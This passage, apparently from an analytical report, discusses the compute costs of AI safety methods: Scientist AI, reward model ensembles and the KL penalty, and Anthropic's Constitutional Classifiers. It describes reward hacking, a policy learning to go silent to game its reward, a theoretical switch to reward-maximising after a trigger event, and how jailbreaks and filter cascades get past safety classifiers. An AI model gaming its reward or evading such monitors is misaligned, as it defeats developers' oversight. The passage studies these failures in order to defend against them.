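Wiblin raised the concern that a system trained to judge whether statements are true might be poor at practical tasks. Language models knew a great deal before they could reliably use a web page, and they needed much more training to become useful agents. Scientist AI could not get this training through reinforcement learning on outcomes. Bengio instead proposes training it on records of what other agents did and what followed, then asking it which action would most probably achieve a goal. This could work where good records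 exist, but the system would not learn from its own mistakes until someone added them to the data and retrained it.

Wiblin also wondered whether habits learned from mathematics and science would carry over to psychology or politics. Bengio expects that if they don't, the system will give probabilities far from zero and one. That would be safer than false confidence, but a guardrail that often gives such uncertain estimates will block many harmless actions. Customers would see this as a loss of capability even if the probabilities were well calibrated.

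LawZero plans to compare a small Scientist AI with an open model of the same size, trained on the same data. This would be a fair test of the capability claim, although a result from a model with fewer than 10 billion weights might not hold for much larger ones. Tests on fine-tuned models will be harder to interpret. Bengio said that most of the open models LawZero had tried scored lower on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A drop in scores might therefore have little to do with the new training objective.

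### Why labs had not taken it up

Wiblin doubted the capability claim partly because companies would presumably invest in a method that made their models better. Bengio answered that companies did not really understand the proposal, and conceded that the mathematics was not yet public. Bengio thinks the larger obstacle is that competition keeps staff at leading labs focused on small improvements to their current approach, even though the labs have the money to try another.

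As Wiblin described the risk, a leading company that moved 20% of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind its main competitor if the idea failed. A company already behind would have less to lose, and Bengio agreed that it might be more willing to take the risk, but neither named such a company.

Labs' inaction before the paper appeared is weak evidence either way, because scarce attention can lead them to neglect good ideas as easily as bad ones. A better test would be whether a small model built with the method clearly outperforms its ordinary counterpart. If it did and labs still ignored the method, Bengio's explanation would look much stronger. If it did no better, Wiblin's doubt would be justified, and safety would be the only reason for labs to adopt the method.

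There is also a case for spending the money on current systems instead. Wiblin said many safety researchers think that fixing the worst problems in those systems might reduce the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%. Going from 10% to zero would then be worth only a quarter as much, even with a much stronger guarantee. Bengio considers even a 1% risk unacceptable and wants researchers to pursue both approaches. That seems reasonable, at least until researchers learn from the small experiments whether Scientist AI works, because its funding so far is small compared with the labs' budgets.

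### LawZero's funding

LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy when Bengio spoke to Wiblin. LawZero started with US$30 million and passed US$35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. LawZero (2025) said the grant would support work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. Bengio expected to have hundreds of millions of dollars soon, enough for a proof of concept, but said training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions.

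On September 16, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to CAD $300 million from Canada and Germany, which would provide part of the larger sum. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that LawZero had received the money, but "up to" means the final amount could be lower. At the exchange rates of recent years, the maximum is a little over US$200 million, about six times what LawZero had raised by May. That would cover about a tenth of the cost of a US$2 billion training run.

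LawZero therefore needs a company or a group of governments to pay for the full version. Bengio has suggested that a coalition of countries might do so, because safety is a public good and a new method could give them a chance to overtake the leading labs. The commitment from Canada and Germany is a first step. Persuading the labs to try LawZero's method may have become harder. Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026) urged their safety-minded employees to go. If many do, LawZero will have more people to recruit, but the labs will have fewer staff likely to argue for its method.

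## Reward model ensembles against the KL penalty

Scientist AI avoids reinforcement learning that rewards a system for the effects of its actions. Most language model developers rely on reinforcement learning, so they have to decide how much to spend on protecting it from errors in the reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a developer trains a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number. If it scores two answers r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a one-point lead gives a 73% chance. The developer then trains a second language model, the policy, to write answers with high scores.

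### How a policy exploits its reward model

A reward model learns from a limited set of noisy comparisons. Human raters typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time. Training favours the answers that score highest, including those the reward model overrates. As the policy changes, its answers look less like the ones people compared, so scoring mistakes become more common. True quality usually rises for a while and then falls, even as the reward model's scores keep climbing. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

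Better reward models have not eliminated overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against a specially trained judge of the same size, which reasons in writing before scoring. The policy's "gold" rating, a stand-in for true quality, peaked at 803 and fell to 501 late in training. With an off-the-shelf judge, the peak was lower but the rating at the same late step was 542, so the better judge had produced the worse policy by then because training continued past the peak.

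### The KL penalty

The standard protection is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

adjusted reward = R(q, a) − β × log[π(a | q) / π₀(a | q)]

Here R is the reward model's score for answer a to prompt q, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give that answer. The logarithm of π/π₀, averaged over the policy's answers, is the KL divergence from the starting model. If training raises an answer's probability from one in 1,000 to one in two, the logarithm is 6.2, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.62 points.

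A policy that maximises the adjusted reward gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(R/β), so a larger β gives more protection against errors in the reward model. If the reward model scores an answer one point too high, its odds relative to a correctly scored answer rise by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 150 at β = 0.2 and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01.

The KL penalty is a heuristic. It needs only one extra pass through the starting model for each answer, but it discourages good changes as much as bad ones.

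### Penalising disagreement

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried a more selective approach. They trained an ensemble of k reward models and compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The last two lower the reward where the models disagree.

These two rules can rank answers differently. Suppose a user asks how to free up space on a server. Answer A gives detailed commands. Four of five reward models give it a high score, but the fifth gives it a low one because one command might delete backups. Answer B gives safe, general advice.

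| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Variance | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 2.6 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 2.28 |
| B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Taking the minimum ranks B higher, while the variance rule ranks A higher unless λ is above about 1.7. The minimum gives the right result if the command does delete backups, but if the fifth model is wrong, using the minimum trains the policy to be less useful.

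Taking the minimum reward across the ensemble resembles the α guardrail, which evaluates an action under the most alarming plausible theory. But the guardrail's theorem requires an exact posterior that includes the true theory. Nothing ensures that at least one of the five reward models is right about a given answer, so the ensemble rule is also a heuristic.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula:

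cautious reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

It gives the worst average score if an imaginary adversary can shift probability towards the lower scores but incurs a penalty of β per unit of KL divergence. The result approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. A developer could therefore set λ from the KL penalty's β, although Hahami and colleagues note that the two values of β need not match.

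For answer A, the formula gives 2.18 at β = 1, close to the variance rule's 2.28. At β = 0.1, the formula gives 1.16, but the variance rule gives −0.6, lower than any of the five scores. The variance is also hard to estimate with a small ensemble. With five members, the typical error is about 71%.

### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of human judges, labelled the comparisons for training the smaller reward models. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds.

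The first test was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. With 44-million-parameter reward models and n up to 12,500, ensembles improved final quality by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when labels were noisy. The minimum and variance rules did not lead to overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy.

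In reinforcement learning, the ensemble's two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but still needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger (β = 0.2), which significantly reduced performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Two of their three tasks used human comparisons. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had similar accuracy on familiar data, but they often disagreed on new answers, especially if their pretraining differed. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they made different choices more than half the time.

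On a summarisation task with the largest reward models, summaries chosen by best-of-n sampling with a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five reward models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. Taking the mean of the members' scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum did worse overall. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging out errors rather than from penalising disagreement.

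Even the more diverse ensembles shared errors, which the models trained against them exploited. About 8% of the answers in the assistant data were in list format, compared with roughly 50% of the model's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the members of each ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes.

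No way of combining scores can fix an error that every ensemble member makes. If all five models give 2 to an answer that deserves −1, the mean, the minimum and the variance rule all return 2. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards those answers. A larger ensemble of the same kind would not help much, just as drawing more samples from a poor approximate posterior would not reveal a hypothesis that the approximation leaves out.

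### What five reward models cost

Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and a training update takes about six. A rough estimate of the overhead assumes that each token of an answer requires one pass through the policy to generate it, one through the starting model for the KL penalty, one through each reward model, and one training update. If the policy has N parameters and each reward model has M, a run with one reward model takes about 10N + 2M operations per token, and four more reward models add about 8M.

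| Size of each reward model | Overhead of using five instead of one |
|---|---|
| 3% of the policy, as with Coste's 44-million-parameter models | 2.5% |
| 10% of the policy | 8% |
| Same as the policy | 67% |
| Five times the policy | 200% |

On the same assumptions, the KL penalty adds 20% to a run in which the policy and the single reward model are the same size. The ensemble's overhead in elapsed time would probably be smaller than the table suggests, because generating text one token at a time is slow for the number of operations involved. But all five reward models need memory. These percentages apply only to the reinforcement learning stage. Users never run the reward models, so the ensemble is a development tax in Leike's terms, unlike the Bayesian adapters that need extra compute for every query.

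Eisenstein's group got the best results from reward models that were pretrained separately, but this takes much more compute. Five such models require four additional pretraining runs. If the reward models are as large as the policy, that adds four times the compute of pretraining the policy. A developer seems unlikely to spend this much compute to raise a win rate from 87.3% to 90%, particularly when the ensemble still over-rewards lists and long summaries.

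An ensemble takes less compute if its members share most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes one reward model with three small output layers, which matched three separate models in a test with 1.3 billion parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of low-rank adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. However, members that share more weights are also likely to make more of the same errors.

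### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, found a way to get much of the benefit with only one reward model in the training run. WARM stands for weight averaged reward models, and it has three steps:

1. Start from one pretrained language model, or from several checkpoints of a single fine-tuning run.
2. Fine-tune M reward models from it, varying the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate.
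3. Average their weights to make one reward model: φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M.

The developer has to fine-tune M reward models, though a search for good settings may produce them anyway. After that, the method adds no overhead to reinforcement learning. A policy trained against an average of six models beat one trained against the best single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by a larger language model. Averaging delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it.

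Ramé and colleagues use a simplified model to show why averaging reward models' weights can work better than averaging their scores. If a fraction p of the fine-tuning runs learn to use a feature of an answer, an ensemble gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while WARM gives it p². A quirk learned by one run in five gets a weight of 0.2 in an ensemble but 0.04 in WARM. In tests with 25% of the labels flipped, WARM memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble.

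By the same formula, a bias that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight, so WARM can't fix it. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, WARM probably will too. The method also works only when the models share their pretraining, so it cannot merge the diverse ensembles that did best in *Helping or Herding?* Because WARM outputs a single score, a developer who chooses it to save compute loses the measure of disagreement between models, which is the uncertainty estimate that made ensembles interesting for safety.

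### Uncertainty from a single reward model

More recent work tries to get that estimate without running several models. A Bayesian last layer keeps the rest of the network fixed and computes a Gaussian posterior over only the final layer. Hahami and colleagues describe this as taking one pass plus a calculation whose size grows with the square of the layer's width. For a width of 4,096, that is about 17 million multiplications per answer, which is negligible beside the billions a large model needs per token. But like the adapter posteriors, this posterior leaves out errors in the rest of the network.

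*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead uses a reward model that predicts several quantiles of the reward. The width of the resulting interval indicates how uncertain the score is. The method also guarantees how often the intervals contain the right value. Such guarantees usually assume that new answers resemble the calibration data, which soon stops being true as the policy trains.

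Labs can also spend extra compute only where it is needed. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2026 method that sends answers with uncertain rewards to a stronger judge. This works only if the uncertainty estimate flags the answers whose rewards are wrong. An ensemble's estimate misses errors that all its reward models share, because the models agree on them.

There is still little evidence that better uncertainty estimates lead to better policies. *RewardUQ* (2026) offers a common framework for comparing the methods but leaves out reinforcement learning, so that other training choices don't obscure the quality of the estimates. Hahami and colleagues give a derivation but no training experiment.

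### What developers adopted

At least one leading developer has used weight-averaged reward models to train models it released. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that reinforcement learning for these open models used an improved version of WARM, with reward models trained on human feedback. Google DeepMind also developed WARM, so this does not show that other companies have adopted the method. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes a similar approach to instruction tuning but does not name WARM in that section.

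Google has also used several reward models at once to train its translation models. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) lists an ensemble that includes a model trained on expert ratings of translation errors, another that rates naturalness, and a general reward model. Models that measure different things may share fewer errors than copies of one model trained with different seeds, but the stated aim was to improve translations, not to measure uncertainty.

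Other developers avoid learned rewards where they can. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every reinforcement learning task for the language model Mellum 2 had an automatic correctness check, so the team did not need a reward model whose noise could dominate training. This works well for mathematics and code, but many questions people ask have no such check.

In these cases developers chose methods that improve the product or simplify training. WARM, for example, raises quality without adding compute to the reinforcement learning run. None of these technical reports justifies a choice of method with a safety theorem.

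### When the starting model is a Bayesian imitator

Developers who use a KL penalty are trusting the starting model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this trust can be misplaced even if the starting model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of trustworthy people.

However, an imitator has to assign some probability to actions that its training data don't rule out. Suppose the people never delete logs to hide an error, but the data don't cover some new situation, so the imitator assigns deletion a probability of one in 1,000 there. A policy that always deletes the logs then has a KL divergence of only log(1,000), or 6.9, from the imitator, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

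Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap can be large and lasting. Their imitator averages over all computable hypotheses about how people act, giving shorter programs more weight. Every such hypothesis has a modified version that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, such as the first day of 2030, and reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. If the modification takes Δ extra bits to write, the modified hypothesis has at least 2^−Δ times the original's prior. Data from before the event fits both hypotheses equally well, so it doesn't change their relative odds.

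Once some simple event happens for the first time, the policy can switch to maximising reward. The total KL divergence is at most about Δ × log 2, however long the policy continues. If Δ is 100 bits, that is about 69 nats. Simple behaviour is the easiest to switch to, and "maximise the reward" takes few bits to describe. More training data helps extremely slowly, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

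The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can compute, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a conversation and received a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They capped the policy's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 in some runs and 20 in others. The policy learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once the silence had begun, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence.

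A KL limit of 10 allows behaviour that has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the starting model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who stays silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you." Another language model rated the original Mixtral's conversations above the trained policy's about 85% of the time at a limit of 10 and 89% at a limit of 20. Lengthening the conversations without raising the limit did not make the silence rarer, so a low average penalty per token is little reassurance.

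The experiment supports only part of the argument, because silence was a simple strategy for reasons other than maximising reward, and Mixtral is not explicitly Bayesian. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a KL penalty would restrain a much more capable policy.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one that Cohen helped introduce in 2021. It keeps every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the people it imitates, by the same rule as the α guardrail, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses gives it. If the true hypothesis is in the set, a policy's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people. In that case, anything the people would never do gets a probability of zero, so no finite KL limit allows it. Because the imitator uses the lowest probabilities, they add up to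 less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks a human for help.

Nobody knows how to compute this for a language model. The obvious substitute would be an ensemble of ten imitators. On the assumptions above, with one reward model the size of the policy, nine more passes through models of that size would add 150% to the compute for reinforcement learning. Some developers could afford that, but it would not provide the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important hypotheses.

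Human help costs money too. The theory guarantees that the cubed probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over unlimited time, but this still permits many questions. A system that asked with probability t^−0.34 at step t would satisfy the condition and ask about 14,000 times in its first million steps. Cohen and colleagues also expect that staying close to what people might do would limit a system's performance. They think performance somewhat above human level is possible, but a company trying to build the most capable model would have a commercial reason to keep the ordinary KL penalty.

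## Anthropic's safety classifiers and their falling compute cost

Reward model ensembles and KL penalties add to the compute used in training, while a guardrail adds to the compute used for every query. Companies seldom publish how much compute their guardrails use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has done so for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block questions and answers that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. These classifiers are heuristics with no proof to preserve, so Anthropic's engineers could change the design to save compute.

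### Classifiers trained from written rules

The classifiers guard against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give information its developers trained it to withhold. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a dangerous subject and could therefore guide a non-expert through a long process. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained the first version in four steps:

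1. Write a "constitution", a list in plain language of forbidden and permitted content. Theirs permits high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.
2. Have a language model without safety training write questions and answers of each kind.
3. Translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and add a pool of harmless text.
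4. Fine-tune language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

The system has two classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. After every token of the answer, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. Anthropic can cover a new danger by adding rules and generating new examples.

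An early prototype classifier, built from the same model it guarded, refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then switched to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and greatly expanded the list of harmless content. The new classifiers reduced the success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and caused it to refuse an extra 0.38% of conversations.

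### Estimating overhead from token prices

Sharma and colleagues did not measure the overhead on Anthropic's chips. They estimated it from the prices Anthropic charges customers. In a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, the average prompt was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607. The guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and Haiku cost $0.80 per million read. An average exchange therefore costs

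guarded model: 19,323 × $3/million + 607 × $15/million ≈ 6.7 cents

classifiers: (19,323 + 607) × $0.80/million ≈ 1.6 cents

The classifiers add about 24% to the cost of running Sonnet, in line with the published figure. Nearly all of their cost comes from reading long prompts. The percentage also depends on the price of the model they guard, so the same classifiers would add less than 5% to the cost of a model priced five times as high as Sonnet. Prices include a profit margin, so they are only a rough guide to compute.

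The refusal figure is less certain. The 0.38% increase was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic's research announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says it was not statistically significant.

Sharma and colleagues presented both figures as evidence that the system was practical to deploy. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same figures had limited the system's "deployment viability". Jan Leike, who had earlier warned about even a 10% tax, co-authored both papers.

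### What Anthropic deployed in 2025

Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind anyway in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published commitments, required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 crossed this threshold but could not rule it out, so it added the protections as a precaution. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. The document describes their compute overhead as "moderate" and gives no number.

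Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the deployed classifiers were smaller than the ones outside testers had attacked, so they needed less compute, and that the company aimed for fewer false alarms. The report warns that these choices might have made the deployed system less robust. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption.

So Anthropic accepted a noticeable compute overhead without a mathematical guarantee, because of an earlier commitment. But the classifiers protect against only one narrow kind of misuse. They do not address an AI agent that deletes a customer's records or pursues a goal of its own, which a Bayesian guardrail would in principle cover.

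### Three changes that reduced the cost

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a redesign of the system. Testing had shown that reading prompts and answers separately left gaps, so they first replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with its prompt. This took about 50% more compute, because a Haiku-sized model now had to read the answers instead of a smaller one.

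They then arranged classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. Since the small classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, it can afford many false alarms. If it needs a fraction c of the larger one's compute and passes on a fraction e of the traffic, then

compute of the cascade ÷ compute of the larger classifier on all traffic = c + e

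Here c was about a third and e about a tenth, for a total of 0.43. The cascade, a newer model and better engineering together reduced compute by a factor of 5.4. The updated larger classifier alone accounted for a threefold reduction, so the cascade contributed less than half of the overall improvement.

The small classifier now used 77% of the remaining compute, so the next step was to replace it with something nearly free. Like the probes that predict semantic entropy, a linear probe takes in numbers the guarded model has already computed. At each token t it multiplies the model's internal activations ψₜ by learned weights w, adds a constant b and converts the result to a probability:

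pₜ = σ(w · ψₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same harmless sentences, ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm towards 50% on that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position in proportion to e^(average score). Positions with low average scores then have almost no effect on training, while high scores on a harmless exchange incur a large penalty.

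In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes on about 5.5% of it. The system scores those exchanges with a weighted average of the probe's score (0.55) and the score from a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.45). This works better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe tends to make different mistakes from the Haiku classifier. With c close to zero and e at 0.055, the formula predicts an eightfold saving over the cascade, matching the figure Cunningham and colleagues report.

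| System | Compute (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the first design still added 23.7% to the guarded model's compute, the final one adds 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. The 23.7% figure may not apply exactly, because the first design was reimplemented for this comparison and guarded a different model. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* estimates the overhead at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. The token-price method gives about 1.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the final system guarded in testing.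 All these estimates are far below 10%, and software security protections have seldom been widely adopted when their overhead was above that level.

The refusal rate fell less than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the small 2025 sample and a different set of rules. In the like-for-like comparison, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the final system refused slightly more often than the cascade did.

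It is also unclear how widely Anthropic uses the version with probes. Cunningham and colleagues tested it for a month in "shadow" mode, scoring real traffic without acting on the scores. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* for the ICLR machine learning conference describes the cascade without probes as the production system. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, in which a fast topic filter determines when to run a check that uses more compute, so at least two leading labs have adopted some form of cascade.

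Anthropic could reduce the classifiers' compute this far partly because the method had no mathematical guarantee to preserve. Each change replaced one imperfect test with another, and Anthropic could judge the result by asking people to attack it again. Bengio's guardrail relies on a theorem that may no longer apply if developers replace the posterior with something that takes less compute.

### What red-teaming can establish

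The evidence for the classifiers comes mainly from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. In one test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the 2025 prototype that refused 44% of traffic, and found no universal jailbreak. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version that blocked chemical-weapons questions. Four of them obtained answers to all eight test questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal.

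Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to jailbreak the final 2026 system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without probes, using automated tools and substantial effort.

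These numbers support the claim that the system now needs much less compute without being obviously weaker, but they are too small to show that it became stronger. If the first and final designs were equally robust and every query had the same chance of success, a result at least this favourable to the final design would occur about 15% of the time.

A low discovery rate is also very different from a bound on the probability of harm. Bengio's bound applies to every action an agent proposes, as long as its assumptions hold, while the rate of one success in 198,000 queries describes what particular people managed in a limited time. Attackers don't choose their queries at random, and someone who finds a working method can reuse it with a chance of success far above one in 198,000.

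Anthropic doesn't present the figures as a bound. In its 2025 safeguards report, it says that confident numerical statements about the risk of catastrophe aren't currently feasible. It instead aims to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way, which is a qualitative standard. This assurance is much weaker than a theorem, but it covers classifiers that a company can afford to run, including any errors their approximations introduce.

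### Predicting how well a probe will work

A probe takes almost no compute to run, but each new model needs its own, and developers have had to train and compare many versions to learn how well a probe will work. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (October 2026), Wu and Wei looked for a way to predict a probe's performance. They trained probes on 20 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. The six tasks included recognising false statements, harmful requests and jailbreaks.

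Their measure of error, E, is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful example below a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. With plenty of labels, the error falls as a power of the model's size N, in billions of parameters:

E(N) = A × N^−α

With fewer labels, the probe covers only part of the distance from guessing to that floor. For D labels,

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

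For one family of models on the true-or-false task, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. With 10,000 labels, the formula predicts an error of about 0.28 for the smallest model and 0.08 for the largest. Wu and Wei fitted such curves to the smaller models in a family and used them to predict the next larger model's error, which they did to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

This is encouraging for the alignment tax, because developers of a larger model get a better probe for almost no extra inference compute. But the error floor falls slowly. Each doubling of model size reduces it by about 14%, so halving it takes a model about 23 times as large. The error is also an average over a fixed set of examples, so it doesn't measure how well a probe performs when it can flag only a few percent of traffic, or when attackers adapt to it.

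### Reserving expensive checks for risky actions

Cascades may let developers use compute-heavy safety methods despite competition, because the methods need not be applied to every action. If a check multiplies the compute for an action by 100, and only 0.1% of actions could cause a catastrophe, checking only those actions adds 0.001 × 99, or about 10%, to total compute. By the same arithmetic, the slow mode of Scientist AI would add about 18%, given the earlier estimate of 180 evaluations per guarded question.

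The saving applies only to inference. A lab that trains a Bayesian predictor from scratch pays for the training even if it consults the predictor once a year. And the 10% figure assumes that a filter can pick out exactly the right actions. A real filter also raises false alarms, and when dangerous actions are rare, these make up most of what it passes on. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the filter catches 90% of those:

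| Harmless actions the filter flags | Actions sent to the expensive check | Overhead of a 100-fold check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 19% |
| 1% | 1.09% | 108% |
| 5.5% | 5.58% | 553% |

The last row uses a false-alarm rate close to the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe passes to the second stage. That rate is practical for Anthropic because its second stage is a small model. With a 100-fold check, the same rate would make the system use more than six times as much compute. A developer could raise the filter's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the filter would then miss more of the dangerous actions.

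Misses are the more serious problem. In every row of the table, a tenth of the dangerous actions never reach the compute-intensive check, which would be 100 out of every million actions. Making the check more accurate, or proving a theorem about it, would not change that number.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade that starts with fixed text patterns and a classifier based mainly on word frequencies, then sends uncertain cases to a small neural network. On attacks like those in its training data, the word-frequency classifier was about as accurate as models that use much more compute. But it labelled 72.2% of attacks from five unfamiliar datasets as harmless, with enough confidence that they never reached the neural network.

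The network on its own caught 97.5% of the unfamiliar attacks, although the published figures imply that it also flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. Sending the network a wider range of uncertain cases helped somewhat, but the filter did not rate most of the missed attacks as uncertain, which is much the same way an approximate posterior fails when it omits a hypothesis.

Anthropic's probe should do better than a word-frequency filter, because a language model's activations reflect meaning as well as vocabulary. Of about 7,000 past attack attempts by people whose work was not used to train the probe, about 1.4% succeeded against the probe alone. The later red-teaming is stronger evidence, because the testers attacked the complete system, in which the probe decided what reached the second stage. But both tests concern weapons-related questions, where Anthropic knows fairly well what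 to look for. A filter for AI agents would have to recognise many kinds of dangerous action, including some that nobody has seen before.

A filter trained on thousands of scripts that ran without trouble could easily approve the maintenance script from the earlier example with high confidence. The Bayesian guardrail, which would have blocked the script, would then never run. The guardrail's theorem would apply only to the actions the filter sent on.

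Developers can use fixed rules instead of relying on a learned filter. For example, they can require the compute-heavy check for every action that changes a live customer database, and block agents from reaching the database any other way. This makes compute use and coverage predictable, but it protects only against dangers that someone thought to list.

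## Differential privacy and the price of a proved guarantee in training

Anthropic spent compute on classifiers that have no mathematical guarantee. Google's use of differential privacy is the closest case of an AI company spending compute on a protection that does have one. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one item in its training data. This matters because language models can memorise passages they were trained on, including personal details, and repeat them to strangers. Google uses differential privacy to train the small language models in its phone keyboard, and in 2025 it released a general language model trained this way from the start.

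### What ε and δ mean

Suppose two datasets, D and D′, differ in a single item. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

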